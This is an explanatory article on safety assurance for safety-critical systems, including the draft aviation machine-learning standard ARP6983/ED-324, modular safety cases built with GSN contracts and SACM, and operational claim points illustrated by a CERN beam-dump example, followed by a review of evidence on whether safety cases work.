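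The catalogue was meant to fill a gap between existing documents. In its 2022 objectives, the club stated what an architecture should achieve but deliberately left out the process for achieving it. Fenn and colleagues noted in the talk that a formal standard is the wrong format for instructional material.

### The aviation standard in late 2026

The formal standard they had in mind was AS6983, the draft from the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee. They wrote in a footnote to the paper that two of them belonged to the committee, and they also mentioned membership in their slides. They gave no names in either place, so it is not certain that Fenn was one of the two.

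SAE now classes the document as a recommended practice, numbered ARP6983, and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. Its publication is running late. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026 and recorded about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. By April 2026 the target had moved to the third quarter of the year, according to EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

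The draft presented in 2025 covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only for components up to DAL C. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a second issue.

The draft's treatment of architecture is mostly about the inside of the learned part. It defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models, plus the data processing they need, that developers treat as a single unit for assurance. This definition addresses where the untrusted part ends. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that developers must also set out the constituent's requirements and logical architecture. But the committee left the existing system-level standards in place, and its slides give no guidance on choosing between monitors, backups and other patterns. In 2023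 Fenn and colleagues found the draft's advice on architecture largely implicit, and the reasons for a separate catalogue still apply.

The DAL C limit applies to the learned component, so a wrapper might still allow its use within a DAL A function. EASA may not readily accept this, because Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency allows no reduction in level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. A developer would probably have to convince EASA that the monitor and backup themselves justify the lower level.

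The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned, by contrast, that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished model. The FAA has been learning from individual projects instead. In one, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is only DAL D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

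## Safety cases in modules and in operation, 2020 to 2025

A developer who adds a monitor and a backup to a learned component still has to argue that the whole arrangement is safe, and revise the argument whenever a part or an operating procedure changes. Fenn's 2020 symposium paper is about dividing a large safety case into modules to make it easier to change. Her 2025 paper is about the parts of a safety case that depend on how people use and maintain the system. Both concern safety-critical systems in general. The 2020 paper's abstract does not mention machine learning, and the 2025 paper does not discuss it.

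Fenn's published work on the subject goes back at least to *A Pragmatic Approach to Reasoning about the Assurance of Safety Arguments* (2004), a paper from a 2003 workshop. In it, Weaver, Fenn and Kelly questioned whether components developed to a higher assurance level are less prone to critical failure, and proposed examining confidence in the safety argument instead.

### Why engineers split a safety case

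The example in the 2020 paper comes from the Industrial Avionics Working Group (IAWG), a consortium of aerospace companies that included BAE Systems. The UK Ministry of Defence paid the group to try out modular safety cases in the 2000s. Three of the paper's four authors, Fenn, Hawkins and Oakshott, took part in that work.

The group wanted to make changes cheaper by tying the cost of re-certification to the size of the change. Its member companies had found that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues reported in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (2007) that it often approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification.

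Suppose a manufacturer stops making a processor and the developer has to replace it. If the safety case is a single long argument, claims that depend on the processor may be anywhere in it. In a modular case, the developer can start with the module about the processor and follow the recorded links to the modules that rely on it.

The IAWG recorded these links as dependencies and guarantees. For example, software element A guarantees G1 as long as dependency D1 holds, and element B guarantees G2 as long as D2 and D3 hold. If G1 satisfies D2, G2 depends on D1 and D3, and the developer has to find support for both. If a change to A leaves G1 intact, engineers should not need to re-examine B.

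Modules also let suppliers argue only about what they know. The supplier of an operating system can state what it guarantees, and on what conditions, without analysing the hazards of an aircraft another company is designing. The aircraft's builder then has to show that the guarantees together make the system safe.

The extra work comes at the start, when developers have to predict likely changes, choose module boundaries that will contain them, and identify the dependencies between modules. If they miss a dependency, they may wrongly conclude that a change to one module has no effect on another. Fenn and colleagues warned that the effort might not be worthwhile for a small system, or one that nobody expects to change.

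For its trial, the IAWG wrote a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft that the ministry was buying from BAE Systems. The project team produced a conventional safety case in parallel, so the aircraft did not depend on the trial. The trial showed that engineers could build a modular case for a real system, but it did not demonstrate the hoped-for saving because the method for re-certifying only the affected parts was still under development.

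### How one module relies on another

In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, a paper for the club's 2007 symposium, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues described how to connect the modules. Their example involves several applications running on one computer. The applications module relies on the claim that the computing architecture prevents undesired communication between applications, but the people writing that module do not need to know how the architecture does this. The architecture module contains a claim about partitioning, which keeps the applications apart.

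Fenn and colleagues proposed linking the applications module to the partitioning claim through a separate contract module. The applications module refers only to the contract, which records the partitioning claim and the reasons it is sufficient. If the architecture changes, engineers can update the contract without changing the applications module. If the applications module cited the claim directly, using what is called an away goal in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a change to the cited argument could force a change to the applications module as well.

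The contract must also include any limits on the supporting claim. In the example, a condition lower down in the architecture module restricts the argument to two partitions, p and q, so an application in a third partition would have no support, even though the main partitioning claim appears to cover it. Fenn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect independently written modules to use matching terms for their conditions, and left proving compatibility for further work.

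GSN now includes contract modules. The SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) lists Fenn, Wei, Hawkins and Oakshott as contributors. The club's catalogue does not show this link to the notation.

### What the metamodel adds

In *Model based system assurance using the structured assurance case metamodel* (2019), Wei, Kelly and colleagues described building assurance cases as manual, lengthy and informal. A metamodel formally defines the elements a model may contain and how they may connect. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), defines the arguments, evidence and terminology of an assurance case in a form that software can read. It covers several existing notations, including GSN, according to the University of York's *Isabelle/SACM* page.

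In SACM, a module is called a package. A package can have an interface that lists the contents other packages may use. OMG compares the interface to a public header file, in which a programmer declares what other code may call. A binding connects packages through their interfaces. The SCSC treats a SACM binding between argument packages as equivalent to a GSN contract module.

In *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel(SACM)*, Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) showed how engineers could use SACM to develop an example from the IAWG project that was expressed in modular GSN. They noted that industry had been slow to adopt modular assurance cases, and discussed the main obstacles and how far SACM might help. The example is evidence that SACM can represent a modular case, but not that it makes safety cases cheaper or systems safer.

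A tool that reads SACM could find a contract that refers to a deleted claim, for example, and controlled terminology could help two suppliers use the word "partition" to mean the same thing. But engineers would still have to judge whether a claim covering only partitions p and q is good enough for a particular aircraft.

A later revision of OMG's standard added an annex with more detail on interfaces and bindings, the features that modular cases need most. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) page lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest formal version, and a beta of version 2.4 from September 2026.

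### Safety cases for systems in use

Developers write a design-time safety case before the system enters service, so it relies partly on predictions about how people will use and maintain the system. An operational safety case is an argument that the system remains safe in actual use, supported by evidence that includes training materials, maintenance logs and monitoring results.

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) pointed out that the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, where histories of the safety case usually begin, was concerned with operations. Most later guidance was written for designers. Operators of systems in service often use bow-tie diagrams, which show the barriers between a hazard and its causes and consequences. Fenn and colleagues accepted that these diagrams are simpler for people who are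 not safety specialists, but objected that an operator who knows only that a barrier must be in place may not understand how it reduces the risk, or how much confidence the designers needed to have in it.

Their alternative builds on *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, a paper from the club's 2011 symposium in which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommended separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument for trusting that safety argument. If the safety argument cites a stress test as evidence that a component can withstand its operating loads, the confidence argument explains why this kind of test is suitable and whether the testers followed the procedure. A mark called an assurance claim point shows where each confidence argument belongs. The SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) also separates a third argument, about compliance with standards and regulations.

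In 2024, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson added another mark, the operational claim point, for places where the safety argument depends on what happens in service. One of their examples is an aircraft door with an emergency chute that deploys automatically when someone opens the door, unless the crew have switched it to manual. Design tests can support the claim that the chute deploys, so an assurance claim point marks that claim. But a safe normal exit depends on the crew switching the door to manual after every flight, so an operational claim point marks that procedure. The operational safety case gives evidence that crew members learn the procedure, rehearse it and have a colleague check it each time.

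Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2025), in *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases*, applied the method to a larger system. It works as follows:

1. Designers write the risk argument, which connects each hazard to the measures that control it.
2. They put an operational claim point on any assumption or evidence that could cease to be valid in service, such as a temperature limit or a servicing record.
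3. For each claim point, the operational safety case gives an argument, with evidence, that the assumption or evidence is still valid.
4. The operator monitors safety performance. If it is unacceptable, engineers revisit the operational argument and, if necessary, the design.

Operators can then concentrate on the claims that concern them and trace each one to the risk it controls. In the 2024 paper, Fenn and colleagues cited the possible use of learning algorithms as one reason to want more continuity between design and operation, but did not discuss them further. Fenn gave a University of York address on both papers, not a BAE Systems one.

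### The dump block at CERN

The most detailed example in the 2025 paper comes from the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN. When the accelerator's protection system detects a dangerous condition, it diverts the beam out of the ring and into a block that absorbs the energy. The block needs time to cool between experiments. The protection system exists to prevent damage to the accelerator, so the example concerns equipment more than people.

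Other researchers had published a safety case for the protection system in 2023, after validating it with CERN. Fenn and colleagues redrew parts of it in GSN and imagined three ways of controlling the block's temperature. They stressed that they were not describing real events at CERN.

In the first scenario, operators wait for a minimum time between experiments. An operational claim point, OCP101, marks where the design argument relies on them, and the operational safety case has to justify the belief that they will always wait. This is plausible while CERN is commissioning the system, because the operators helped develop the procedures, understand the danger and face little pressure to run many experiments.

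In the second scenario, monitoring shows that more and more experiments are starting before the block has cooled. New operators may not know why the interval matters, or experienced ones may have become complacent. Either would cast doubt on the evidence about training. But the calculated cooling time might also be too short, in which case the block could overheat even if every operator followed the procedure. Commercial pressure could add to the problem.

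The engineers in this scenario decide to measure the block's temperature directly, and an automatic control prevents a new experiment until the block is cool enough. The new control needs its own confidence argument. Fenn and colleagues remove OCP101 because the operators no longer control the timing.

Fenn and colleagues should probably have put another claim point in its place. A temperature sensor can drift and someone has to maintain it, so the safety of the automatic control depends on maintenance in service. Elsewhere in the paper, they attach an operational claim point to the maintenance of a system that monitors the power supply to the accelerator's magnets, and the same reasoning applies here.

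The third scenario combines the two controls, which can conflict. For example, the sensor may show that the block is cool before the minimum time has passed. Waiting until both controls permit an experiment may be safer, but operators would need training on this rule. Fenn and colleagues used the scenario to argue that different operators may run the same system differently, and may therefore need different operational arguments.

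### Criticism of safety cases

A long safety case can still miss the danger. After an RAF Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led a review that strongly criticised safety cases as box-ticking. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the outsourced Nimrod safety case had produced a lot of paper. He also listed past fuel leaks, heavier use of the aircraft and growing maintenance problems in an ageing fleet. Operational claim points could help with such changes because they require engineers to record the service conditions that the safety argument depends on, although a badly reasoned answer to a claim point would only add paperwork.

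Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) argued more broadly in *Safety Cases* that there is little evidence that spending on safety cases improves safety more than spending the same amount on other safety work. Most of the support comes from interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects, and there are credible alternatives, such as detailed prescriptive standards. They did not conclude that safety cases are ineffective, and acknowledged that few safety activities have better evidence.

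They asked anyone proposing a new method to justify the need for it, explain how it should work and say how to evaluate it. The modular work does the first two fairly well. Re-certification is expensive, and modules could reduce how much engineers have to re-examine. The IAWG trial also ran alongside a real project, close to the industrial setting that Habli and colleagues wanted for case studies. But the method's developers reported the results themselves, and they had no measured savings to report. A year after the 2020 paper, Habli and colleagues still regarded the wider adoption of modular safety cases as an open question.

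They also suggested that safety cases may work partly by making engineers think harder about their system, which might not happen if software produced the cases. This matters for SACM because automation could make safety cases both cheaper and less useful.

There is less evidence for operational claim points. The CERN safety case had independent authors, which makes it a better test than an example designed to suit the method. However, Fenn and colleagues had to guess at CERN's procedures because they could not see them. They also reported no trial with operators, although in 2024 Fenn and her co-authors had planned to evaluate the idea with designers and operators. Habli and colleagues wrote that a purely illustrative case study has "explanatory value, but no external validity", and this applies to the 2025 paper.

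Habli and colleagues also took confirmation bias seriously, the tendency to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. Confidence arguments offer some protection because the people writing them have to identify what they do not know about each claim, and contrary evidence may lie in those gaps. The monitoring in the CERN example offers more protection because it can show that a claim is false, but it still relies on operators to report problems and managers to act on them.

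In February 2025, Fenn's co-author Hawkins argued in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that better processes would improve practice more than new notations and tools. Operational claim points fit this view only if designers and operators use them to decide what to monitor and when to change the system, and they would do little if used only as a drawing convention.

Habli and colleagues outlined a study to test whether safety cases work. For airborne software, it would compare a structured safety case, a table of hazards and the documents that the aviation standard DO-178C requires, using differences in software-related safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues thought it plausible that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but would reduce such events for a system that taxis an unmanned aircraft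 autonomously. They expected the study to be expensive and were unsure whether industry would fund it.
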